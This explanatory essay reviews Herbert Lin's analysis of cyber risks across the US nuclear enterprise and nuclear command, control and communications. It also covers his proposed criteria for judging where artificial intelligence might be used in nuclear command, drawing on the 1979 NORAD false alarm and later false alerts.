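# Herbert Lin's Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons and the Risk of AI in Nuclear Command

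## The book and the weaknesses it finds in US nuclear systems

Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Stanford University Press, October 2021) examines how computer failure or intrusion could affect US nuclear forces. It covers the whole nuclear enterprise: the warheads, the laboratories and factories behind them, the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carry them, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, computers, facilities and links through which a president receives warning and directs the forces. Earlier government reports had mostly focused on whether hackers could get into the command system. CISAC, the Stanford research center where Lin works, billed the book in an event notice of the same title (2021) as the first to consider cyber risk across the whole enterprise.

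Lin earned a doctorate in physics at MIT and worked on defense policy and arms control for the House Armed Services Committee from 1986 to 1990. He then directed studies of information technology policy, including computer security, at the National Research Council until 2014, when he moved to Stanford. His June 2021 article, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, is drawn from the book and summarizes its argument.

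### What NC3 has to do

In the article, Lin divides the work of NC3 into five functions. The Pentagon uses the same five, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) explain in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology.

- Planning means preparing options for the use of nuclear weapons. Staff officers write some in advance for contingencies they can foresee, and have to be able to draft others during a crisis.
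- Force management keeps weapons and crews safe and ready. Training a missile crew belongs here, and so does routine maintenance.
- Situation monitoring is the watch on friendly and hostile forces. An infrared satellite picks up a missile within minutes of liftoff, for example, and ground radars then follow it.
- Decision-making covers the consultation before an order, such as a conference between the president, senior commanders and perhaps an allied leader.
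- Force direction turns the decision into action. A command center in Omaha can send an emergency message to silos, bombers and submarines, whose crews must establish that it is genuine. Orders to stop an operation travel the same way.

What officials call the always/never requirement underlies all five. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without that order. *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper (Hays, 2026), calls the first half positive control and the second negative control. The two conflict because a lock that keeps a rogue crew from arming a warhead can also jam and stop a crew with a valid order.

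Lin's first chapter uses the computer security terms for what an attack can compromise, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access the information. Integrity means that nobody has changed or deleted it without authority. Availability means that authorized users can reach the information or service when they need it. A dead communications link is a loss of availability, and it threatens the "always" half of the rule. A loss of integrity is worse, because altered data could either corrupt a valid order or make peacetime look like the start of a war. A loss of confidentiality breaks neither half directly, although Lin points out in the article that a leak of the president's deliberations would put pressure on the president to choose one course over another.

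To do any of this, an attacker needs a vulnerability and an access path, meaning a route to that vulnerability. Much of Lin's argument depends on these paths, which may run through a network, a supplier's component or a careless employee.

### The weapons complex

The United States has produced no entirely new nuclear explosive device since the Cold War ended, and it observes a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. Scientists therefore judge the condition of the stockpile largely by computer simulation, using data from old tests and from new experiments that involve no nuclear explosion. Lin warns in the article that if someone quietly altered the programs or the data, scientists might pass a faulty warhead as sound or order repairs to a good one. He considers tampering by a trusted employee with full clearances the hardest to guard against.

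Attackers could also target manufacturing. Computer-controlled machines shape the high explosive that squeezes a weapon's fissile material to critical mass, and the tolerances are very tight. Corrupted instructions could make the parts slightly wrong, though Lin expects that later inspections would probably catch them. He also worries about the electronics that time the detonation sequence, because someone could introduce a flaw at any point from the making of a component to the weapon's final assembly.

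Lin thought the nuclear weapons complex was better defended than the systems the Defense Department runs. In the SolarWinds breach of December 2020, intruders reached many organizations through a software supplier. The Department of Energy reported that the malware had stayed on business networks and had not touched nuclear security functions, but Lin was skeptical. He replied that networks organizations describe as fully separate often turn out not to be, and that people carry data between them.

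The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later gave some grounds for that skepticism. It found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the stockpile, had fully met only four of six basic cybersecurity requirements on its conventional computers, including those used in weapons design, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*. The agency's officials told GAO that the weapons themselves currently contain little information technology at risk because they are old, but that those entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*.

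### Delivery systems

Aircraft, missiles and submarines depend on computers for navigation, propulsion, sensors and weapons release. In the article, Lin gives the example of the F-35 fighter, which is to take over carrying American nuclear bombs for NATO and needs at least eight million lines of code. A fault or an intrusion could leave a bomber unable to release its weapon at the right moment, or unable to take off because its computers keep restarting. Lin cites a 2016 press report that only one of six F-35s could take off during a test. Subtler changes might do as much harm. A few altered instructions could make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar, or a submarine noisier, without the crew knowing.

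Suppliers add to the risk because the Defense Department buys components and software from many companies, each of which is a possible way in for an adversary. Disconnecting a weapon from military networks helps somewhat, but an adversary may still get physical access to it.

The best public evidence here comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The auditors read reports of security tests the Pentagon ran on weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine major programs. The Pentagon's testers had routinely found flaws that could keep a weapon from carrying out its mission. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and went largely unnoticed, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. In one case, highlighted in OODA Loop's *GAO: Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (2018), two testers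 got into a weapon within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Program officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every program and its tests did not imitate the full range of attackers. Lin adds from the same report that testers could not always examine proprietary software and skipped some tests that would have interfered with operations.

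The GAO report is only indirect evidence about nuclear forces, and it may also overstate their weaknesses. GAO withheld the names of the weapons for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many have a nuclear role. The systems were still in development, and their builders may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Sean Lygaas, a journalist at CyberScoop, noted that one weapon had kept out remote intruders, though not insiders. The report does show that the same department, buying other complicated weapons in the same years, let basic errors through and did not recognize them.

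### Command, control and communications

Cyber threats to NC3 put its information at risk. A corrupted sensor feed could report an attack that isn't happening or conceal one that is. A training tape caused a false warning in 1979, with no hacking involved. A broken communications link could leave crews without orders. Damaged planning databases would produce bad options, and the errors might not be discovered until someone tried to carry out one of those options.

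The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes how the system that assesses an attack on North America draws on two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, which work on different physical principles. This gives some protection against false warning, because an intruder who wanted to fake an attack would have to deceive both kinds of sensor or break into the system that combines their data.

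A real case of missing information occurred on October 23, 2010, when launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based force. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes according to the official account in Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010), and nearly an hour according to others. Investigators traced it to a replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot. The loose card jammed communications between the missiles and all five control centers connected to them by buried cable, as the Associated Press reported in *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*.

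This was a hardware fault, not an attack, as Lin acknowledges. Officials said at the time that they had no evidence of foul play and that the Air Force had never lost the ability to launch, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon: Equipment outage at Wyoming nuke site*. The United States also keeps aircraft whose crews can launch these missiles remotely. Lin uses the incident to show what a malicious actor might achieve, and it does show that one small component could cut off a whole squadron. But it provides no evidence about whether an outsider could have reached that component.

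### Why the legacy system was hard to reach

Despite these weaknesses, many senior military leaders described the cyber threat to the existing NC3 system as "fairly minimal". Lin quotes the phrase in his article, citing 2019 Senate testimony by General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command. He largely accepts the judgment, but he disputes a common explanation for it, that the equipment is too old to hack.

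Age helped protect NC3 from cyberattack, since its designers had no internet to connect it to. But the military has been adding new components for thirty years, including communications systems, and the commanders say the threat stayed low. Lin attributes this to engineers plugging the new parts into the old architecture. The legacy system consists largely of point-to-point connections, in which a dedicated circuit joins one place to another and carries nothing else. An intruder in an unrelated military or civilian computer has no route into that circuit to exploit the vulnerabilities that may well be there.

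If the system is protected by its isolation rather than its age, the military can replace old parts fairly safely as long as it keeps them isolated. Giving up that isolation is the bigger change, and the military plans to do it. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command was moving to "a networked IP-based national C3 architecture". IP, the Internet Protocol, is the addressing scheme that lets any machine on a network send data to any other unless something blocks it. On such a network, an attacker can use a weakness in one machine to get into the next, and defenders have to rely on software barriers instead of separate wires. Lin also expects the new system to be more complex, which brings vulnerabilities of its own, and more entangled with conventional military networks.

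The "fairly minimal" assessment deserves some caution because it comes from the people responsible for the system and outsiders cannot check it. Isolation also does little against a hostile insider or a tampered-with component. Keeping the old system indefinitely is not a realistic option either. In the same 2019 testimony, Hyten called it resilient and reliable but said that its ability to function would be in question within about a decade.

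### Modernization in 2025 and 2026

Replacement of NC3 systems is now well under way. By some estimates NC3 includes about 250 systems, and its last major upgrade was in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing it would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The Congressional Research Service and Cortino and Murphy describe the status of the main programs as follows.

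| Task | In service | Replacement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting missile launches from space | SBIRS satellites | Next-Gen OPIR satellites | Contractor moved first launch to 2026; polar satellites due in 2028 |
| Communicating during a nuclear war | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | In development |
| Airborne command center for the president | E-4B aircraft | E-4C aircraft | Due in the mid to late 2030s |
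| Relaying orders to submarines | E-6B aircraft | E-130J aircraft | Due in the late 2020s; Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038 |
| Airborne command post for launching land-based missiles | E-6B aircraft | "Looking Glass-Next" | Air Force announced a first meeting with industry in December 2025 |

Cortino and Murphy report that the programs are at different stages and have run over budget and behind schedule. GAO's 2026 review of weapons programs also found serious cost, schedule and design problems with the new Sentinel land-based missile, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress*. Some of NC3's problems are administrative. Strategic Command's chief has led the NC3 enterprise since 2018, but Hays argues that other organizations still hold too many of the responsibilities.

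The trend that most concerned Lin has continued. Cortino and Murphy describe NC3 communications moving onto "internet-like networks" and digital services that the military may not have proved under wartime conditions. Hays, who cites Lin's book, expects the shift from analog to digital equipment to improve speed and resilience but also to introduce weaknesses that the analog systems did not have.

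Official findings on whether the new NC3 is secure are scarce. Since fiscal 2018, Congress has required the Pentagon to assess the system's cyber resilience every year. For fiscal 2021 it also required a plan to fix the problems the assessment had identified, which Lin reads as a possible sign that the first results were worrying. Further laws ordered an independent review of the risk that cyber problems could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent nuclear use, and then a defense built around specific threats to NC3. These laws show that legislators are concerned, but they give the public very little information about how the systems performed.

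Outside the nuclear field, defense leaders were still working to secure legacy hardware against cyber threats in December 2026, eight years after GAO's report, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit on January 12, 2026, to assess how effectively the department has reduced cybersecurity risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems. The *Project Announcement* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026) does not name the systems.

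## How added functions and misread intrusions raise nuclear risk

Lin argues that a modernized NC3 system could be less secure than the old one, partly because of what its users want. Commanders want systems that work faster, offer more options and exchange more data with other systems. They seldom want security for its own sake, since it helps them only by keeping those functions available during an attack. In *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, Lin argues that functionality usually takes priority when it conflicts with security.

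Each added function tends to make the system more complex. Better programming tools can offset this, as compilers did by letting programmers write in readable languages instead of machine code, but only as long as the tools keep improving. Complexity weakens security because it gives attackers more code, and more interfaces between components, in which to find a flaw. Defenders also find it harder to judge whether the system is secure, because the possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Lin quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who said in 1980 that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones.

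Lin's main example is the plan to integrate conventional and nuclear operations. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's project to connect every service's sensors and weapons in one network, and General Hyten said in 2020 that nuclear command, control and communications would operate partly within it. In the Federal News Network interview *The nation's last line of defense is controlled by really, really old technology*, Lin said that a command system for both kinds of operation must be more complex than one for nuclear operations alone, and that he doubted the benefits were worth the risk. He told the Hoover Institution that security staff should be refusing some of the features generals ask for.

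Deadlines make things worse, because an insecure system is quicker and cheaper to build than a secure one with the same functions. Once the system is in service, people get around its safeguards. Lin attributes this to users seeing security measures as an obstacle to doing their jobs well, rather than to laziness. His December 2021 slides mention passwords on sticky notes and the all-zero codes that were supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of Minuteman III missiles in the mid-1970s. Lin thinks military operators have a particular incentive to weaken such locks, because they prioritize the "always" half of the always/never requirement.

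Lin is generalizing here from other software. He acknowledged in 2021 that few details of the new NC3 architecture were available, so he could not show how much complexity it would add or how many flaws would result.

### Lin's design remedies

Lin would have designers start by defining a nuclear system's "minimum essential functionality", the smallest set of functions it must perform. For NC3, this would cover the most important parts of what officials call the thin line, the connection between the president and military commanders, which must survive a nuclear attack. A bomber crew, for example, might not need to report damage to headquarters or receive new targets in flight. Some complicated features would stay, such as the sensors that stop a warhead from exploding until they detect the physical conditions of a real delivery. Engineers would build a simple working system first and add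 to it later. They could also use the minimum set as an independent backup.

Someone then has to defend that list against requests to add to it. The military services control the money for NC3 equipment and mostly fight with conventional weapons, so Lin expects them to settle many small decisions in their own favor. He wants Strategic Command to have its own funds for the nuclear mission.

Lin would also run the old and new systems side by side for an extended period and check the new system's outputs against the old one's. Operators find many bugs only after years of use, so a new system lacks the thirty years of corrections behind an old one. Lin concedes that this would require more people and money. The comparison also could not check the added functions that worry him most, because the old system does not perform them. Parallel running would also prolong the military's dependence on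 equipment whose makers have gone out of business. Lin told Federal News Network that replacement parts may have to come from eBay.

Testing should involve a red team, a group that plays the adversary and is free to act as a capable and determined enemy would. Lin once watched an Army brigade exercise in which the opposing force was supposed to be free to invent its own tactics, but its members told him that they faced tight restrictions on cyber operations. He wants red-team results to reach the officials who oversee a program, because its managers have reasons to neglect bad news. Operators should work as if an intruder were already in their networks.

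Finally, people should be able to take over a minimum set of automated tasks, such as planning where bombers will refuel in the air. They could then check whether a computer's answer is plausible and do the work themselves if the computer failed. Engineers have to design for manual control from the beginning, which they have not always done. Lin cites a Navy ship that software faults left unable to move in the 1990s.

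Most of this is ordinary good practice, and Lin says that his principles are not new, but it is difficult to get anyone to follow them. Anna Miskelley, then a graduate student, observed in American University's *Book Review* that policymakers are hard to persuade when NC3 has had no major incident since 1985. She thought Lin could have emphasized more that security also preserves functionality, because a compromised system may do nothing useful.

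### How an intrusion could lead to escalation

Lin's second chain of causes depends on what leaders believe about an intrusion, so it can raise nuclear risk even if the intruder damages nothing. The book's motivating question is how dependence on computers could lead to a nuclear war "that no sane person would want", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2022 Books of Note* (2022).

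The article sets out five scenarios. The chapter abstracts of Lin's book add a sixth, in which someone provokes a war through information operations on social media. In an October 2021 talk to a Strategic Command audience, summarized in SMA's *Cyber Risks in Nuclear Escalation Scenarios* (2021), Lin also spoke of attacks on military supply chains and of using cyberattacks to disarm an opponent.

A defender can mistake espionage for an attack because spies and saboteurs use the same methods to penetrate a system. What happens next depends on the payload, and the defender cannot know the intruder's purpose until it runs. Suppose the United States detects Russian or Chinese software in its NC3 system during a crisis. Moscow or Beijing may only want reassurance that Washington is not preparing a nuclear strike, but Washington has to consider that the software may be there to disable its forces.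 Jon Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a real reason for suspicion: Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, began as a reconnaissance operation.

Entanglement, the use of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional purposes, can cause a similar misunderstanding when that equipment is attacked in a conventional war. American early-warning satellites watch for intercontinental missiles, but they also detect the shorter-range missiles that armies fire in conventional wars. In a war between the United States and China, the two sides might therefore interpret a cyberattack on one of these satellites differently.

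Chinese commanders see the satellite as helping American forces defend themselves against conventional missiles. They consider disabling it an ordinary military measure, and they may think their limited purpose is obvious because nobody has used or threatened nuclear weapons. American officers see that part of their nuclear warning system has stopped working during a war. They may conclude that China is preparing a nuclear strike, or that they could soon be unable to use their own nuclear weapons. If they put nuclear forces on alert as a precaution, the Chinese commanders may suspect an American first strike, because they believe they have done nothing to justify the alert.

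The same thing could happen with the roles reversed, which may be more dangerous. Lindsay thinks the riskiest pairing is a country with a small arsenal and weak cyber defenses facing a strong nuclear power that is good at hacking, such as North Korea facing the United States. The weaker country has fewer weapons to spare and more reason to fear losing control of them. Lin focuses on American systems, but one of his remedies applies here. He would require impact statements in US war plans, so that planners had to consider whether an adversary might mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. He would also make conventional and nuclear forces less integrated and keep communication channels open between nuclear opponents.

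A country that had secretly found a way to disable its opponent's nuclear forces would feel no need to back down in a crisis. The opponent, unaware of this, would believe itself as strong as ever and wouldn't back down either. The first country could correct this mistake by revealing what it had done, but the opponent would then repair its systems and the advantage would disappear. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem. He considers it the most dangerous of the 21 paths to escalation he catalogues, because leaders on both sides could reason well from what they know, without panic or confusion, and still choose war. It does require an intrusion that can disable a nuclear deterrent, which he thinks would be extremely difficult.

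Lin describes a scenario in which an attacker plants malware in some of its opponent's bombers or missiles, provides clues that let the opponent find a few examples, and says there are many more. The opponent must then work out how much of this is bluff while the crisis continues. Lin leaves open what the opponent would do. It might give in, or it might use the weapons it still trusts.

Leaders have intelligence services to verify reports, but they also read social media. Lin worries about short, emotional messages without context, especially since people under stress tend to rely on quick intuition. False public information could therefore affect a nuclear decision without anyone breaking into a military computer.

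These scenarios are hypothetical, and none has caused a nuclear crisis. Lindsay judges all of his very unlikely, although he thinks even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war matters. He also points out that a leader who realized command systems were failing might decide to end the crisis instead of escalating it.

### Decision time and launch on warning

A short deadline makes each of these situations harder to resolve. Technicians need time to find out what malware does or to inspect bombers that an enemy claims to have infected, and diplomats need time to ask why a satellite has stopped working. In the secret-advantage case, a longer crisis gives the unsuspecting side a chance to discover the intrusion. With more time, leaders can also check an alarming report and think about it more calmly.

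Launch on warning leaves the least time to decide. It is the option of firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before any enemy weapon has detonated. Land-based missiles create the pressure to launch quickly because an enemy could destroy them in their silos if the president waited. Lin argues in his slides of December 6, 2021 that giving up this option would allow technical staff to look for a cyber failure before anyone acted on the warning. He concedes that doing so would make deterrence somewhat less credible. A more drastic change would be to eliminate the land-based missiles, which would remove the reason to hurry.

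Lin's argument depends on how the risk of a false warning compares with the risk of a real attack. He notes that cyber failure becomes relatively more important as an attack on the missiles becomes less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and a convincing false warning has a 1 in 100 chance, and that sensors would always detect a real attack. Ten out of every eleven convincing warnings would then be false. If real attacks were ten times rarer, about 99 in 100 would be false.

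Miskelley describes the main objection to giving up launch on warning. The option is meant to strengthen deterrence, and an adversary who expected the United States to wait might see an opportunity to destroy the country's ability to retaliate. Giving it up could therefore raise the 1 in 1,000 in the example. According to Miskelley, Lin replies that bad data from a cyber defect is more likely than a deliberate nuclear war, so the danger of launching by mistake outweighs the loss of deterrence.

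That reply is incomplete, because the likelihood of deliberate war may depend on the policy. The effect would depend on how much an attacker would gain if the president waited. Destroying the silos would still leave submarines able to retaliate, so the gain might be small. But the submarines need orders, and an attack that killed the leadership or cut its communications might prevent them from receiving any. The case for waiting is therefore stronger if the command system can survive a first strike, but neither Lin nor his critics can show from public information how well it would.

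### What a safe record can show

As a further objection, Miskelley points out that none of the United States' 32 nuclear weapons accidents led to an accidental detonation or a war. She attributes this to redundancy and variety in the nuclear enterprise, which Lin discusses in the book. Lin accepts that the old system has a good record and uses it as the standard a new one should meet. But he told the Hoover Institution that safeguards had "fortunately and luckily" stopped past false alarms from leading to a counterattack.

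The record of 32 accidents without a disaster is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each accident had been an independent trial with the same chance of disaster, that record would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of up to about 9 percent per accident. By the same reasoning, the 36 years without a catastrophic NC3 failure, from 1985 to the book's publication, are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 8 percent. The real figures may be far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from knowledge of the safeguards, because the counts are too small to show it.

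Past accidents involving nuclear bombs tested the safety devices in the bombs, so they are weak evidence about whether a hacker could corrupt a warning network. False alarms are more relevant because they tested the people and procedures that would also have to catch a false warning caused by an intruder. Some of that protection should carry over to a modernized system if the military keeps independent sensors and requires several people to act before a launch.

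A network that gives up its isolation also loses the protection isolation provided. Lin told Federal News Network that countries hold back their wartime cyber capabilities until they need them, so there is no reason to assume that the United States has seen the worst attacks in peacetime. Although an old system's decades without serious trouble are fair evidence about its faults, they are weak evidence of how its replacement would withstand a determined attack.

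### Does the shape of the network matter more?

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), a colleague of Lin's at the Hoover Institution, argues that writers on the subject have paid too little attention to network structure. She starts with the number of important nodes and the routes between them. A network built around a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. A network with many small nodes and alternative routes keeps working after losing several of them.

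A nuclear network's structure therefore affects what an attacker can hope to achieve. If the network has a few vital hubs and no conventional role, an attacker can be fairly sure what a successful intrusion would do, and might be tempted to follow it with a nuclear first strike. When conventional forces share the hubs, someone is more likely to attack the hubs for conventional reasons and escalate inadvertently. Schneider combines the two features as follows, using "accidental" for a launch that no government chose.

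| | A few large hubs with limited routes | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| Used only for nuclear forces | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Schneider complicates Lin's case for the old architecture and its separate circuits by pointing out that early warning once depended on a small number of satellites, so losing even a few would have been devastating. Both can be right, since the old system may have been harder to break into but more badly damaged by a break-in.

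Schneider also gives reasons to think that added complexity can sometimes help. Modern warning systems draw on many kinds of sensor, and an attacker would need a separate way into each kind to disable a large share of the sensors. Using some of them for conventional missions need not be destabilizing if the network can still work after losing any one of them. Lin's simplicity rule therefore needs a qualification, because a redundant link adds parts but may be worth having, as with the independent backup system he himself proposes.

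The two agree more closely about data. Although there may be many sensors, their reports increasingly go to a few processing centers. Schneider considers manipulation of the information at those centers more likely, and more dangerous, than an attack that shuts them down. Even a small alteration could make operators distrust everything they receive, and if forces were already on high alert, the confusion could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons. Schneider applies these hypotheses to public descriptions of nuclear forces, and researchers have yet to test them against the layout of a real NC3 system.

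Schneider reports that cyber operations have shown little tendency to make crises more violent, whether in studies of past operations, war games or survey experiments. In war games and in historical false alarms, people have been very cautious about acting on nuclear warnings, especially when they suspected a cyber problem. That counts against scenarios in which a misread intrusion quickly leads to a launch, although players in a game do not face real missiles. But the war games also suggest that having a secret cyber weapon can make players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the weapon threatens an opponent's ability to retaliate.

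## Lin's test for using AI in nuclear command

Lin extended his argument from cyber risk to AI in the June 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). He starts by observing that machine learning is still a way of programming computers. The programmer has the machine find patterns in data instead of writing out each instruction, but the resulting program runs on the same kind of hardware. Since the nuclear enterprise uses computers everywhere, AI could be used anywhere in it, and most of those places are far from the launch decision.

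Lin is interested in uses of AI that fall between software that suggests the next word as staff officers write reports, which nobody objects to, and giving ChatGPT the launch codes, which no one has seriously proposed. These uses include predicting which missile parts will fail, plotting a cruise missile's route, combining data from several sensors, and suggesting courses of action to a commander.

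If AI is software, the weaknesses Lin found in nuclear software apply to it too, and machine learning adds some of its own. An engineer can in principle trace how a conventional program gets from input to output, but a trained model's rules are a vast set of numbers that people generally can't translate into reasons. Because the model works by statistics, it can detect a pattern that usually accompanies an attack without establishing what caused the pattern this time. Bad training data produces bad answers, which users will notice only if they have something to check them against. One of Lin's earlier remedies, running an old system beside a new one, would be less useful with AI. It would still reveal when the two disagree, but engineers might not be able to find out why.

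### An AI that attacks satellites

Note 22 of the article cites pages 108–10 of the book, in the chapter on nuclear scenarios. It supports a case in which a military authorizes an AI to launch nonnuclear attacks on satellites that track targets for conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may see a threat to its deterrent. This is the entanglement problem again, and the AI raises nuclear risk without being part of nuclear command.

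Lin's slides from autumn 2025, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, give a more concrete version. In February 2008 the US Navy used an SM-3, a missile-defense interceptor, against a satellite. The Navy had changed the software and added instruments but had not modified the missile. The ship used Aegis, a highly automated combat system to which Lockheed Martin is now adding AI. Lin points out that no political commitment requires a human in the loop for antisatellite attacks. He finds it easy to imagine China mistaking an AI-driven SM-3 launch for such an attack.

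China could make the same mistake even if an American officer had ordered the launch. But delegating the order to an AI removes a person who might have asked what else the satellite was for. Planners would have to answer that question before delegating.

### The 1979 false alarm

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls a distortion. Lin tells the story in much the same way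 as the newspapers.

After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility afterwards for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

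Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, who reported an attack by about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive quotes this account from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former colleague.

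Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers had caught the error in a memo to Carter, included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Some sensors sent their data directly to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working, and detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Officers conferred and ruled the warning false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

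By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, so some officers were skeptical from the start.

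Lin argues that an AI responsible for combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have reported a real attack. A realistic exercise, by definition, contains the data a real attack would produce. If the data are equally likely in both cases, no analysis of them can distinguish an attack from an exercise. That requires other information, which Lin states in his slides exists only outside the nuclear command and control system (NC2), the people, processes and policies that NC3 technology serves.

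In 1979, the officers got their contrary evidence from the warning sensors themselves, along routes that bypassed NORAD's computer. An AI that received only NORAD's processed picture would have reported an attack. If it had also received the direct feeds, its data would have contained the contradiction, and even a simple conventional program could have flagged it. Lin's conclusion is therefore too strong for the 1979 alarm, but it holds if an exercise or an intruder supplies false data through every feed at once.

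Extra feeds help only if the designers keep them separate. An AI that merges them into one picture could hide disagreements that officers need to see. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip made NORAD's computers send messages reporting missiles that did not exist. Strategic Air Command's duty controller had bomber crews start their engines even though NORAD said over the phone that it saw no launches. Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers, according to Hart and Goldwater's Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). This check was only partly independent of NORAD. The satellites and one type of radar reported to all four main command posts, but data from every other sensor went through NORAD.

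Training an AI would also be difficult because nobody has ever recorded a mass missile attack. Developers would have to use simulations much like the one that caused the alarm. Real data would not solve this problem. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack, so a model that always output "no attack" would have been right every time.

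### The six criteria

Lin's article lists six conditions that make a proposed use of AI less risky.

- Mistakes would cost little. If an AI wrongly predicts that a part is about to fail, a crew replaces it too early.
- Companies are doing something similar, so the military can build on their experience and their measures of success.
- People have time to review the output. They do when an AI helps choose targets before a war, but not when it chooses them in real time.
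- Someone can check the output against known facts. This is possible for many optimization problems, but rarely for an adversary's intentions.
- Operators can carry on without the AI if it fails.
- An independent safeguard can limit the worst consequences. Lin's example is a means of disabling a missile that an AI has launched by accident, though he does not suggest letting an AI launch missiles.

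For Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2025), Lin applied these to the five functions of NC2 in a "strawman" assessment, a rough draft meant to attract criticism.

| Condition | Force management | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making | Force direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial world is doing it too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
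| Adequate time for human review | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outputs can be judged on ground truth | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| AI can be separated from the rest | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Worst consequences can be mitigated | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |
| Lin's count | 6 | About 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The counts are correct if "usually" counts as one, and "sometimes" and "depends" as half each. But Lin calls the criteria incommensurate, meaning that they concern different kinds of risk and have no common unit. Nobody can say how many extra minutes of review would make up for having no way to stop an accidental launch. He wants policymakers to consider which conditions are present and judge them together, and he describes the checklist as the start of a discussion.

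Lin also says that an application makes more sense the more conditions it meets. This is close to the single score he rejects. Suppose an AI for relaying launch orders met every condition except low stakes and a way to limit the damage. It would score four, about the same as situation monitoring, yet a single failure might start a nuclear war. Some of the conditions would work better as requirements than as points. Lin comes close to this view when he says that a narrow set of uses should always be avoided.

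### Is there time to review a missile warning?

The "yes" for review time under situation monitoring is the most doubtful entry in the table. Much of what officers monitor changes slowly, and an analyst could spend a day checking how an AI interpreted a photograph of a missile base. But situation monitoring also includes missile warning. Early-warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could change how officers process and verify sensor data.

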